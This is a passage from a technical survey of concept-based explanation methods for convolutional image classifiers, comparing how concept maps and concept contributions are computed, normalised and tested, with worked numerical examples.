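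Each value in the map is a measured change in the score, so the method needs no filtering rule. Lucieri and colleagues found these maps much easier to read than their gradient maps, even where shapes overlapped, and closer to the annotated locations. On face photographs, the maps for "bald" covered the forehead and bald areas almost perfectly.

The maps also showed that some vectors did not match their labels. The map for "sideburns" never picked out sideburns, only beards in general. The network classified faces as male or female, which probably did not require distinguishing one kind of facial hair from another.

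Lucieri and colleagues warn, however, that covering part of an image can distort the score, because the covered image is unlike anything in the training data. In the zoo photograph, a black square on pale grass adds sharp dark edges, which might activate the layer as a stripe would. Covering the grass would then raise the score, and the map would show grass as evidence against stripes. They suggest filling the gap with plausible image content instead. The patch size also limits the map's detail, since the method cannot separate two things that are always covered together.

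### Weighting the feature maps

A layer's activations already lie on a grid, so it is possible to make a map without returning to the pixels. *Visual-TCAV* and *ConEx* both do this with a pooled CAV, which has one weight $p_c$ for each channel. They multiply each feature map by its weight, add up the results and replace negative values with zero:

$$M_{ij} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c p_c F_{ijc}\Big) .$$

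This is the Grad-CAM formula with weights from the CAV instead of from the gradient of a class logit.

Computing the map takes one run of the first part of the network and no gradients. De Santis and colleagues report 1 to 2 minutes per image for seven layers on a consumer graphics card, but that time includes computing their class attributions, which requires gradients at 300 points.

The map has the same resolution as the layer. On a 7 × 7 grid, each cell stands for a 32 × 32 block of a 224-pixel image. Earlier layers have finer grids but may not detect the concept yet. In De Santis and colleagues' examples, earlier layers gave a sharper map for church pews but did not recognise "car" well. Their paper therefore shows maps from several layers side by side.

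The raw values have no natural scale, because they depend on the length of the CAV and the size of the layer's activations. Rescaling each map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1 puts all maps on the same range, but it also gives every image a bright spot, including images that do not contain the concept.

De Santis and colleagues set the scale from the example pictures instead. They compute a raw map for each picture and summarise it with the contraharmonic mean, which is the sum of the squared values divided by the sum of the values. This gives most weight to the strongest activations. For a map with the values 4, 1, 0 and 0, the ordinary mean is 1.25 and the contraharmonic mean is 3.4. The median over the concept pictures becomes the upper bound $u$, and the median over the negative examples becomes the lower bound $\ell$. The normalised map is

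$$\hat{M}_{ij} = \frac{\min(\max(M_{ij}, \ell), u) - \ell}{u - \ell} .$$

Elisha and colleagues use only an upper bound. They average the activations of all the concept examples, compute the map of that average, and take its highest value, $n$:

$$\hat{M}_{ij} = \min\Big(1, \frac{M_{ij}}{n}\Big), \qquad n = \max_{i,j} \, \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c p_c \, \mu^{+}_{ijc}\Big) .$$

The table compares the three scales on invented raw values, with $\ell = 1$, $u = 5$ and $n = 4$. The lowest raw value in each photograph is 0.

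| Position | Raw value | Stretched per image | *Visual-TCAV* | *ConEx* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoo photograph: zebra's flank | 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Zoo photograph: zebra's legs | 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Zoo photograph: grass | 0.8 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Photograph of a lake: brightest position | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.20 |

A lower bound removes activation at the level of the negative examples, which would otherwise stay faintly visible and could be either a weak detection or just background. The single bound in *ConEx* also tends to be low. The examples peak in different places, and averaging flattens those peaks, so $n$ can never exceed the average of the individual peaks. More positions therefore reach full brightness.

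De Santis and colleagues tested how much the choice of scaling matters, using a network trained on photographs with small letter tags. On photographs without the tag being mapped, maps stretched per image had an average brightness of 0.44 for one letter and 0.27 for another. With bounds from the contraharmonic mean, the averages were 0.003 and 0.001. Bounds from each map's maximum were even stricter, while bounds from the ordinary mean let through about ten times as much as the contraharmonic ones. Stretching per image did nearly as well on photographs that contained the tag, so a demonstration using only those photographs would hide how poorly it does when the tag is absent.

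*ConEx* also makes the vector differently, using segments of pictures instead of whole pictures. A segmentation model finds the part of each picture that matches a phrase such as "yellow beak", and Elisha and colleagues carry its outline through the network layer by layer so that they use only activations from inside it. The negative examples are segments of other concepts. This should keep the background out of the vector, and so out of the map.

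Both teams restrict their maps to convolutional networks, because in an image transformer the activations at one position can carry information from anywhere in the picture.

### Splitting the score exactly

After ReLU and normalisation, the values in a map no longer add up to anything in particular. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, propose a map whose values add up to the concept score. The score is a sum over positions and channels plus a bias, so they add up the channels at each position and give every position an equal share of the bias. With $Z$ positions,

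$$M_{ij} = \frac{b}{Z} + \sum_c v_{ijc} F_{ijc}, \qquad \sum_{i,j} M_{ij} = v_C \cdot f_l(x) + b = s_C(x) .$$

For example, take a layer with two channels on a 2 × 2 grid. The feature maps are

$$F_1 = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad F_2 = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix},$$

the channel weights are 1 and −0.5, and the bias is −1. The weighted sum of the feature maps is

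$$\begin{bmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix} .$$

Each of the four positions also receives a quarter of the bias, −0.25:

$$M = \begin{bmatrix} 1.75 & -1.25 \\ 0.75 & -0.25 \end{bmatrix} .$$

The four values add up to 1. Computing the concept score directly also gives 1, because the first channel contributes 3, the second −1, and the bias −1.

This is completeness for the concept score, not for the prediction. It holds on the layer's grid and needs no gradients or baseline image. But to display the map, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues enlarge it, blur it and remove the negative values. In the example, removing the negative values leaves 1.75 and 0.75, which add up to 2.5, so the picture overstates the score. An analyst who wants the exact split needs the values from before this processing.

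The bias matters because it can be large compared with the rest of the score. Without it, a map may be positive everywhere and show little. If the bias in the example were −6, each position would receive −1.5, and the map would be

$$\begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & -2.5 \\ -0.5 & -1.5 \end{bmatrix} .$$

The concept score is now −4, so the classifier would label the concept absent, but the displayed map would still have a bright corner. It therefore helps to print the score next to the map.

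Sharing the bias equally is a convention, because the bias has no location. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues mention an alternative, which is to subtract from each activation its average over a set of background images:

$$M_{ij} = \sum_c v_{ijc} \big(F_{ijc} - \mathbb{E}[F_{ijc}]\big) .$$

The values in this map add up to the difference between the image's score and the average score, but computing them requires a background set. A concept vector calculated as a difference of means has no bias term, so its boundary is set halfway between the average score of the concept images and that of the negative images.

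The next table compares the methods for one image of 224 × 224 pixels. Every run covers only the first part of the network.

| Method | Runs | Level of detail | Do the values add up to the concept score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad-squared, VarGrad | 15 forward, 15 backward | Pixels | No |
| Relevance propagation | 1 forward, 1 backward | Pixels | Approximately, without the bias |
| Covered patches | 401 forward | Patch | No |
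| Weighted feature maps | 1 forward | Layer's grid | No |
| Exact split | 1 forward | Layer's grid | Yes, before negative values are removed |

The exact split seems the best starting point for a convolutional network because it takes little computation and its values have a clear meaning. Covering patches is a useful check because it tests whether a grid cell reflects the part of the image it lies over. A cell's activation can depend on a much larger area.

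### One weight per channel or one per position

The exact split works with either kind of CAV, but the maps can look very different. Kim and colleagues flatten the layer's activations into one list before training the classifier, so their CAVs are position-sensitive. In a layer with a 7 × 7 grid, such a vector has 49 times as many weights as a pooled CAV.

A pooled CAV follows from the requirement that a channel has the same weight everywhere, $v_{ijc} = p_c$. The weight then moves outside the sum over positions:

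$$v_C \cdot f_l(x) = \sum_c \sum_{i,j} p_c F_{ijc} = \sum_c p_c S_c, \qquad S_c = \sum_{i,j} F_{ijc} .$$

The score depends only on the channel totals $S_c$, so an analyst can obtain a pooled CAV by summing each feature map and training the classifier on the totals. Averages work equally well because they differ from the totals only by a constant factor, which disappears when the vector is scaled to length 1.

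For a difference of means, the order does not matter. Subtracting the average totals of the two sets gives

$$\bar{S}_c^{+} - \bar{S}_c^{-} = \sum_{i,j} \big(\mu^{+}_{ijc} - \mu^{-}_{ijc}\big) = \sum_{i,j} v_{ijc} ,$$

which is the ordinary position-sensitive vector added up over positions. That is why *Visual-TCAV* can make the full vector first and pool it afterwards. A trained classifier offers no such shortcut, since training on totals generally leads to different weights from training on the full list and averaging later.

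Pahde and colleagues use each channel's highest value instead of its total, which also gives one weight per channel. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues expect this to make the score less dependent on an object's size, though they did not test it. However, the map's values no longer add up to the score. In the 2 × 2 example, both channels have a maximum of 2, so the score would be 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, while the map still adds up to 1.

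Pooling suits convolutional networks because they apply the same filters at every position, so if the zebra moves to the right, its activations roughly move with it. A position-sensitive classifier has to learn each position from separate examples, and with so many weights it can easily pick up coincidences. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues compared pooled and position-sensitive vectors on 148 everyday objects, using 50 pictures with each object and 50 without it. Pooling raised average accuracy from 83% to 85% for the classifiers and from 80% to 82% for the difference of means. The pooled vectors' maps also matched the objects' outlines better.

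In one such coincidence, their maps showed that the position-sensitive vector for "building" often responded to the upper corners of a picture. The researchers suspect that the corners indicate whether a photograph was taken outdoors, since the sky would be there. But a true sky detector would highlight the whole sky. They explain the response to corners by noting that convolutional networks pad the borders of an image, which gives the network information about absolute position. Pooled vectors still showed the pattern, but much less often.

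Nicolson and colleagues studied position dependence on purpose. They measured how much weight a CAV gives to each position by taking the length of its slice there:

$$\text{norm}_{ij} = \sqrt{\sum_c v_{ijc}^2} .$$

They preferred the length to the average because large positive and negative weights at a position could average to zero even if the position had a strong effect.

Then they controlled where the concept appeared in the example pictures. In one set of experiments, they made CAVs from images with the concept only on the left or only on the right, using *Elements*, their collection of artificial images that each contain four coloured and textured shapes. For photographs, they greyed out either the middle or the edges. In both cases, the weights were large where the concept had appeared and close to zero in some of the other regions. A CAV for "stripes on the left" also gave higher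 scores to images with stripes on the left than to those with stripes on the right.

A concept vector whose weights vary by position can distort a concept map. Suppose most of the striped example pictures happen to have their stripes on the left, so the vector gives a channel a weight of 1 on the left and 0.1 on the right. If the channel's activation is 2 on both a zebra on the left and a striped fence on the right, the map shows 2 for the zebra and 0.2 for the fence. A viewer would conclude that the layer hardly detects the fence's stripes, when the difference comes only from the vector's weights.

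Example pictures without any such bias do not fully solve the problem. Nicolson and colleagues made 30 CAVs for "striped", each with different random pictures. The norms averaged over all 30 were even across the grid, but each individual CAV was uneven in its own way. A map made from one CAV can therefore have bright and dark regions that reflect the choice of random pictures. Pooling removes this source of error because every position has the same weights.

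A pooled CAV cannot represent position as part of the concept. If moving an object only moves its activations, the channel totals stay the same, so "stripes on the left" and "stripes on the right" produce the same pooled CAV. Nicolson and colleagues needed separate CAVs for these two concepts to test a network with classes such as "striped triangles on the left". For that class, the TCAV score was high with the left-hand CAV, but with the right-hand CAV it was often no different from a random vector's score. The network's response to stripes therefore depended on where they were.

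Some real concepts also involve position. Photographs of skin lesions, for example, can have dark borders, or dark corners left by the instrument's round opening. A map from a pooled CAV can show where the layer detects darkness, because the feature maps keep their grid. But the vector doesn't encode position, so the map might also highlight a dark lesion in the centre. In the earlier layers that Nicolson and colleagues examined, the position-sensitive CAV for "dark corners" had its largest weights in the corners.

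The CAV for "dark borders" had large weights only along the top, which suggested that the example pictures were lopsided. When Nicolson and colleagues made new CAVs after randomly flipping the pictures, accuracy improved but the weights became only slightly more even, so the imbalance may partly come from the network. Plotting the norms before making any maps would reveal imbalance from either source. If the concept does not depend on position, a pooled CAV is safer.

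## Combining a concept's location with its effect on the output

A concept map for "striped" might highlight the zebra and the fence equally. An analyst who wants to know which stripes raised the "zebra" logit needs a contribution map, a heatmap of where a detected concept affected the output for a chosen class. Making one requires a map of where the network detects the concept and an attribution that divides the class output among parts of the image or of a layer. The earliest method measured how well the two match, and later methods multiply them.

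### Measuring the overlap

*CAVLI* (Shukla, Bharati and Turk, 2023) combines CAVs with LIME, an older method that uses superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. LIME hides random combinations of superpixels, records the class output each time, and fits a linear model that predicts the output from which superpixels are visible. Each superpixel's coefficient estimates how much its presence raises the output.

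*CAVLI* fits a second linear model to the same partly hidden images, this time to predict their conceptual sensitivity. Each superpixel now has a coefficient for the class, $\beta$, and one for the concept, $\alpha$. The correlation between the two lists measures the overlap, and the final score multiplies it by the sensitivity of the full image:

$$\text{CDS} = \text{corr}(\alpha, \beta) \cdot S_{C,k,l}(x) .$$

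The table applies this to invented coefficients for the zoo photograph and for a version with a plain wall instead of the fence. The sensitivity is 2.4 in both.

| Superpixel | "Zebra" | "Striped", with the fence | "Striped", with a wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flank | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Legs | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Fence or wall | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Grass | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Correlation** | | **0.43** | **0.99** |
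| **Score** | | **1.02** | **2.39** |

The wall more than doubles the score, although that part of both photographs does not affect the "zebra" output. The score therefore depends on whether the concept also appears in irrelevant places, which has no bearing on how much the zebra's own stripes contributed.

The score's sign is also unreliable. Suppose adding a concept lowers the output, so the sensitivity is −2, and hiding the flank brings the sensitivity closer to zero. The flank then has a negative coefficient for the concept and a positive one for the class. If the other superpixels follow the same pattern, the correlation is negative, and multiplying it by the negative sensitivity gives a positive score even though adding the concept lowers the output.

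Another problem is that Shukla and colleagues ran their ImageNet experiments on the penultimate layer. If the logit is just a weighted sum of that layer's activations, its sensitivity is the same for every image, whether or not patches are hidden, so the second linear model has no variation to fit. Using probabilities avoids this, but in a two-class network the sensitivity then depends on the image only through the output, so the heatmaps for any two concepts would differ only in scale and sign. With more classes, the heatmaps can differ in other ways, but the output still strongly affects them. Using an earlier layer, or a linear model fitted to the concept score, would measure location more independently of the output.

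Shukla and colleagues also tested whether the score reveals bias. They trained a smile classifier on celebrity photographs in which women smiled more often than men. The average score was 0.013 for smiling women and 0.004 for smiling men. They see this as matching the bias in the data, but the score has no fixed scale, so it is hard to tell whether a difference of 0.009 is large.

### Why sensitivity is not contribution

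*CAVLI* uses sensitivity for both its concept heatmap and its final score. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) object to this use because sensitivity measures how much the output would change, while an attribution measures what contributed to the actual prediction. They credit Schrouff and colleagues with correcting this in TCAV by adding integrated gradients.

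Sensitivity and contribution can differ even without saturation. Suppose a logit equals $2a_1 + 5a_2$, and a photograph has $a_1 = 4$ and $a_2 = 0$. The logit is more sensitive to $a_2$, but its value of 8 comes entirely from $a_1$.

Concept Relevance Propagation, the method that Achtibat and colleagues propose, treats each channel as a concept and needs no CAV. It traces the class output back through the network with layer-wise relevance propagation, which gives each neuron a share called its relevance. At a chosen layer, it sets the relevance of every other channel to zero before continuing towards the pixels:

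$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} \, m_j R_j .$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is what neuron $i$ adds to the input of neuron $j$, $z_j$ is that neuron's total input, and $m_j$ is 1 for neurons in the chosen channel and 0 for others. The heatmap shows which parts of the image supported the channel's contribution to the class, and its values add up to that contribution. In one example, a "fur" channel contributed more to the class "dog" than an "eye" channel did.

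A channel's activation is a poor substitute for its relevance. Achtibat and colleagues show that the images that activate a channel most strongly are not always the ones in which the channel matters most for a class, because relevance also depends on the layers above.

Channels have no names, so an analyst has to guess what each one represents from example images. A CAV has a name from the start but spreads over many channels. *Visual-TCAV* and *ConEx* combine the two approaches by attributing the output to channels and positions, then weighting the channels with a pooled CAV.

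### From feature maps to a concept's contribution

De Santis and colleagues calculate a concept's contribution to class $k$ in six steps. The second part of the network computes the logit $z_k(F)$ from feature maps $F$.

1. **Attribute the logit to the feature maps.** Integrated gradients, with all-zero feature maps as the baseline, give every activation a share of the logit:

$$\text{IG}^k_{ijc} = F_{ijc} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial z_k(\alpha F)}{\partial F_{ijc}} \, d\alpha .$$

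2. **Keep the positive shares.** ReLU sets the negative ones to zero.

3. **Rescale them.** For each class, take the rise in the logit from the baseline, $\Delta z_k = \text{ReLU}(z_k(F) - z_k(0))$, and divide it by the largest rise of any class to get $\Delta \hat{z}_k$. The positive shares for class $k$ are then scaled to add up to this value:

$$A^k_{ijc} = \frac{\text{ReLU}(\text{IG}^k_{ijc})}{\sum \text{ReLU}(\text{IG}^k)} \, \Delta \hat{z}_k .$$

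4. **Weight the channels.** The weights come from the pooled CAV. Negative weights become zero, and dividing by the largest weight gives the most concept-related channel a weight of 1: $\hat{p}_c = \text{ReLU}(p_c) / \max(p)$.

5. **Mask the positions.** Multiply the result at each position by the normalised concept map $\hat{M}_{ij}$, which is near zero where the network does not detect the concept.

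6. **Add everything up.** The total is the concept's contribution:

$$a^{k} = \sum_{i,j} \hat{M}_{ij} \sum_c \hat{p}_c A^k_{ijc} .$$

The values just before the final sum form a contribution map. De Santis and colleagues instead display the concept map and print the contribution next to it, so a fence can be bright on the map even if it added nothing to the contribution.

Because of the third step, the contributions for the class with the largest rise always add up to 1, whether its logit rose by 2 or by 20. They can be used to compare concepts or classes within an image, but not to compare the strength of the evidence between images.

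The fourth step can favour vague concepts, so a high contribution from a poorly separated concept is suspect. A CAV concentrated in one channel collects only that channel's share, while one with equal weights on all channels collects all their positive shares wherever its map is bright. When De Santis and colleagues diluted 30 example pictures with 30 random ones, the contribution rose slightly. They attribute the increase to background evidence entering the score, and note that the dilution also lowers the map's upper bound.

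### Two concepts in the same place

A golf ball's dimples and its round shape occupy the same pixels, so a saliency map cannot show which of them affected the output. *Visual-TCAV* can tell them apart using its channel weights.

Suppose a layer has three channels on a 2 × 2 grid whose positions cover the zebra's flank, its legs, the fence and the grass. The logit is a weighted sum of the activations with no constant, so each integrated gradient is an activation times its weight. "Zebra" has the largest rise of any class.

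| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation at the flank | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Activation at the legs | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Activation at the fence | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Activation at the grass | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight for "zebra" | 1 | 0.25 | −1 |
| Total share of the logit | 6 | 1.5 | −2 |
| After steps 2 and 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| CAV weight for "striped" | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| CAV weight for "furry" | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

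Both concepts have a raw map value of 6 at the flank and 3 at the legs. If the map's bounds are 0 and 6, the normalised values are 1 and 0.5, and the two concept maps are identical. The contributions are not:

| | Flank | Legs | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Furry | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

For "striped", the flank's value is $1 \times 4/7.5 + 0.5 \times 1/7.5 = 0.60$, where 7.5 is the sum of all positive shares. "Striped" has a higher value than "furry" because its CAV gives more weight to channel 1, which supplies most of the evidence for "zebra".

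### Evidence against the class

In this example, the fence lowered the "zebra" logit by 2, from 7.5 to 5.5. Both contributions would be the same without the fence, because the second step removes its negative share and the third step sets the total to 1 in either case. An analyst therefore couldn't use the contributions to find out why the network was less certain about this zebra than about others.

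Dropping negative shares also changes the proportions. Channel 1's contribution of 6 units is 109% of the net rise of 5.5, but its share after rescaling is 80%.

De Santis and colleagues drop these shares because they want to measure support for the chosen class. For a two-class network with a single output, they explain the other class by reversing the sign of the logit, so evidence against "male" becomes evidence for "female". With many classes, no single class is the opposite of the chosen one.

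Keeping the negative shares would still not reveal all negative evidence. In one *Visual-TCAV* experiment, a network learned to answer "zebra" whenever an image lacked the letter tags for the two other classes. *Visual-TCAV* correctly gave the zebra tag a contribution near zero, but it could not attribute the prediction to the missing tags. If an absent tag leaves its channels at zero, their shares are also zero, because integrated gradients multiply by the difference from an all-zero baseline. Explaining such a prediction would require a baseline in which the tags are present. The Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity of Schrouff and colleagues can use such a baseline, since it allows an image to have less of a concept than its baseline.

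### Why the contributions do not add up

"Striped" and "furry" contribute 0.75 and 0.50, which add up to 1.25, although the total to distribute for the class was only 1. Both concepts use channels 1 and 2, so the same evidence counts towards both. A third concept with the same CAV as "striped", perhaps "black-and-white", would add another 0.75 without changing the other two.

The total can also be too low. A single concept with full weight on channels 1 and 2 would receive only 0.83, because the map halves the evidence from the legs. The total also excludes channels that no CAV covers.

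De Santis and colleagues warn against adding the contributions of different concepts, because concepts can overlap in meaning and location. For example, a car includes its wheels. Averaging one concept's contribution over many images is still possible, since that doesn't combine different concepts. They also acknowledge that the method provides no way to verify whether a list of concepts covers everything the network has learned.

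In Concept Relevance Propagation, every neuron in a layer belongs to exactly one channel, so the channels' relevance adds up to the layer's total. CAVs lack this property because several of them can include the same neuron. This overlap is often unavoidable for concepts that people care about, so a chart that shows the concepts' contributions as slices of a whole would be misleading.

### Fusion and masking in ConEx

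Elisha and colleagues also multiply a concept map by the relevance of the channels, but they obtain the relevance $S^k_{ijc}$ from layer-wise relevance propagation. Their concept importance map is

$$\text{CIM}_{ij} = \hat{M}_{ij} \sum_c \text{ReLU}(p_c) \, S^k_{ijc} .$$

Unlike *Visual-TCAV*, this formula keeps negative relevance. It gives "striped" a total of 5.625 and "furry" 3.75 on the zebra grid, where relevance is again activation times weight. The ratio is still 3 to 2, but the values are not scaled to a fixed total.

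*ConEx* then gives each concept a weight by hiding it. It blacks out every region where the concept map exceeds its mean, runs the network again, and records the relative drop in the probability of the class:

$$w = \frac{p_k(x) - p_k(x \text{ without the region})}{p_k(x)} .$$

The final heatmap is the sum of the importance maps of all the class's concepts, each multiplied by its weight. Elisha and colleagues clip the result where concepts overlap, to stop the values from becoming too large.

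The weight measures the effect of hiding a region rather than the effect of the concept alone. In the example, "striped" and "furry" have identical maps, so *ConEx* hides the same pixels for both. If the probability of "zebra" falls from 0.95 to 0.19, both concepts get a weight of 0.8. Hiding the flank also removes the animal's outline and colour, so the weight includes their effect too.

Redundant concepts have the opposite problem. If either of two concepts in different regions is enough to keep the probability high, hiding just one barely lowers it. Both then get a weight near zero and almost vanish from the final heatmap, even though hiding both would lower the probability sharply.

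As written, the formula can also make the heatmap show evidence against a class as support for it. If a concept has negative relevance and hiding it raises the class probability, its weight is also negative, so the product is positive. Displaying the importance map and the weight separately would avoid this.

### Choosing the concepts automatically

*Visual-TCAV* requires an analyst to choose concepts to test and collect pictures of them. *ConEx* automates both tasks. The language model GPT-4o lists visual attributes for each class, such as "floppy ears" and "black nose" for golden retrievers. The segmentation model GroundedSAM then outlines each attribute in the class's images.

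The method keeps an attribute only if GroundedSAM finds it in at least 15% of the class's images and its outlines overlap the outline of the whole object with an average IoU of at least 20%. These two filters left 3,602 concepts for the ImageNet collection of everyday photographs, 348 for a set of bird species and 189 for dog breeds. Raising both thresholds to 40% made the heatmaps less faithful, probably because it removed useful concepts, while lowering them to 5% and 10% added noisy ones.

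This procedure saves much work, but it makes *ConEx* less suitable for finding mistakes. The language model lists what is typical of the class, and the second filter favours attributes on the object. If a network recognises buffalo by the grass around them, "grass" may never enter the list. Elisha and colleagues hope that sensible concepts will reduce the influence of accidental background patterns. That may make a heatmap look more reasonable, but if the network relies on the background, the explanation should include it. An analyst who suspects such a shortcut should add the concept by hand.

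Bianchi, Campi and colleagues, in *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification*, use the classifier's activations to propose concepts, whereas the concepts above are proposed without the classifier. For each image, they sort similar feature maps into three to eight groups and crop a rectangle around a strongly active area in each. They then use matrix factorisation to look for recurring patterns in the activations of all the crops. The 50 crops that best match a pattern become the example pictures for a CAV, and *Visual-TCAV* can use these pictures as if a person had collected them. After removing incoherent concepts and merging similar ones, they had 4 to 12 per class.

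This approach can find background concepts that no one thought to list, although a person still has to work out what each set of crops represents. Bianchi and colleagues say that it ignores areas the network does not use. However, they select areas by activation, and Achtibat and colleagues point out that strong activation does not imply relevance to the prediction. Some extracted concepts may therefore be present but unused, and the later attribution step would have to identify them.

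### Present everywhere, used rarely

*Why Fake?* (Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas, 2026), a study of deepfake detection, shows how far a concept's presence can diverge from its use. It provides separate presence maps and contribution maps for 16 concepts in a network that classifies faces as real or fake.

Their concept detectors are linear, like the classifiers behind CAVs. At each position, a detector multiplies the channels by a fixed set of weights $w$ and checks whether the result exceeds a threshold:

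$$w \cdot x_{ij} - b > 0 .$$

The weights are the same at every position, as in a pooled CAV. However, the method learns them without labeled examples, so they are not CAVs in the usual sense, and the researchers had to name the concepts afterwards. It also learns a second vector per concept to represent how the concept changes the activations, whereas an ordinary CAV uses one vector both to detect a concept and to represent its direction.

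The presence map marks the positions where the detector exceeds its threshold. For the contribution map, Vanian and colleagues compare the image's logit with that of an artificial baseline in which every detector is exactly at its threshold. This resembles the concept-occluding baseline of Schrouff and colleagues, but it neutralises all the concepts together. The contributions and a residual add up to the difference in the logit, so the user can see from the residual how much of the prediction the concepts leave unexplained. *Visual-TCAV* and *ConEx* do not provide this measure.

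Several of the 16 concepts show why one kind of map cannot replace the other. The table gives each concept's presence in the test images and the network's sensitivity to it for the class "real".

| Concept | Real images | Fake images, by method of forgery | Sensitivity for "real" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Background" | 100% | 100% | −0.13 |
| "Real-eyes" | 84% | 7–80% | 0.84 |
| Unnamed concept | 0% | 0% | 0.98 |

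The "background" concept would be highlighted in every presence map, yet it has almost no effect on the output. The network is highly sensitive to the unnamed concept, but that concept never appears, so its presence cannot have supported any prediction. These two concepts show the difference between sensitivity and contribution in a real network. Another concept, "fake-neck", pushes the output towards "fake" but appears in 97% of real faces. A user who saw only its name and presence map would probably conclude that most real photographs were fake.

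Vanian and colleagues tested the concepts by transferring them between images. They kept one image's concept-neutral activations, added another image's concept values, and found that the prediction matched that of the second image in 87% of cases. With two classes, at least half of randomly chosen pairs would match without any transfer, so the effect is smaller than the figure suggests. In a further test, adding or removing chosen concepts corrected 99.8% of misclassified images. Both tests show that the concepts together strongly influence the output, but neither checks whether a contribution map divides that influence correctly among concepts and positions.

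### Does overlap show that the network used the concept?

Shukla and colleagues argue that if a decision depends on a concept, the regions that matter for the decision should overlap with those of the concept. They then treat a high overlap as evidence that the decision depends on the concept. This converse does not follow, because a region contains many things. For example, the grass under a buffalo's feet may overlap with the relevant region only because the same superpixel also contains the hooves.

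*Visual-TCAV* and *ConEx* require the concept and the evidence to share channels as well as positions. This stricter requirement rules out many accidental matches, but a network can still use a concept's channels without using the concept.

Suppose at one position, channel 1 responds to narrow stripes and channel 2 to broad ones. Their activations are 3 and 1, and their weights for "zebra" are 2 and −2, so the logit is 4. The example pictures for "striped" contain both kinds of stripe, so the CAV weights the two channels equally. The concept map has its maximum value of 1 at this position, and "zebra" has the largest rise of any class.

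*Visual-TCAV* discards the negative share of channel 2 and scales the positive share of channel 1 to 1. "Striped" therefore receives a contribution of 1, which means that the whole prediction is attributed to it. In *ConEx*, the relevance values of 6 and −2 add up to a positive value. Blacking out the region would probably make "zebra" less likely, so the concept would get a positive weight here too.

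However, the logit does not depend on how striped the image is. Lowering both activations by 1 reduces the amount of "striped" but leaves the logit at $2 \times 2 - 2 \times 0 = 4$. Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity for the logit would therefore be zero. The network relies on the difference between narrow and broad stripes, so "narrow stripes" would be a better name for what it used. Overlap in channels and positions supports only the weaker claim that the prediction used features associated with the concept, not that the concept itself raised the output.

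An analyst can check for this before accepting a high contribution. One sign is a large amount of negative attribution in the channels that the CAV weights most heavily, which *Visual-TCAV* computes in its first step and then discards. A more direct test is to subtract some of the CAV from the activations at the highlighted positions and rerun the second part of the network. In the stripe example, the logit would not change. Repeating the subtraction with random vectors of the same length would show whether a drop in the logit is specific to the concept or would follow any disturbance of that size.

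## Experiments with planted cues and removed concepts

Nobody knows exactly how much an ordinary image classifier relies on stripes, so researchers have no correct answer to compare a concept contribution with. Some therefore train networks on artificial images in which they control which cues are useful. Others remove a concept from an ordinary network's input or activations and record how far the output falls.

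### Bars: a cue that does not matter

*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) introduced the simplest of these datasets. Each image contains one red or green bar, and the class depends on whether the bar is horizontal or vertical. Because the researchers generate the images, they can change only a bar's colour and measure how much the network's output changes. The average of these differences is the true effect of colour on the network's output.

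Schrouff and colleagues used the bars to test Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity (ICS). They made colour independent of orientation and trained a three-layer network that classified every test image correctly. Recolouring the bars changed the network's output by only 0.001 on average, so an accurate method should give colour a contribution close to zero.

The network nevertheless encoded colour. CAVs for colour separated red bars from green ones perfectly in all three layers, and colour passed TCAV's significance test as a relevant concept in two of them. ICS correctly gave colour scores close to 0 for individual images, compared with about ±50% for orientation. The orientation scores fit the scale of the output, since a confident prediction lies about 50 percentage points from a neutral one.

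An unused cue is not always this easy to detect. In a second network, which classified the bars by colour, linear classifiers could barely detect orientation, scoring 0.59 in the first layer and 0.51 in the third on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The orientation network is therefore the more demanding test, because its CAVs for the irrelevant concept look excellent.

### When an unused cue goes along with the label

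The test is still easy in one respect, because colour and orientation were independent. Goyal and colleagues varied how often each colour appeared in each class and compared the true effect with the TCAV score. They did the same with an object pasted into photographs of bathrooms and showers.

| Cue | Share of class 1 with the cue | Share of class 2 with the cue | True effect | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
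| Red bar | 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Red bar | 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Red bar | 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Pasted object | 60% | 40% | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| Pasted object | 99% | 50% | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Pasted object | 99% | 1% | 0.69 | 1.00 |

A mild correlation was enough to give colour a TCAV score of 0.76 in a network that ignored colour. The scores also barely distinguish a moderate effect from a large one.

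The CAV itself is a likely cause. If green bars are more often vertical, a vector made from green and red examples also points slightly towards "vertical". ICS uses the same vector, and Schrouff and colleagues list this kind of confounding among the limitations it inherits from TCAV.

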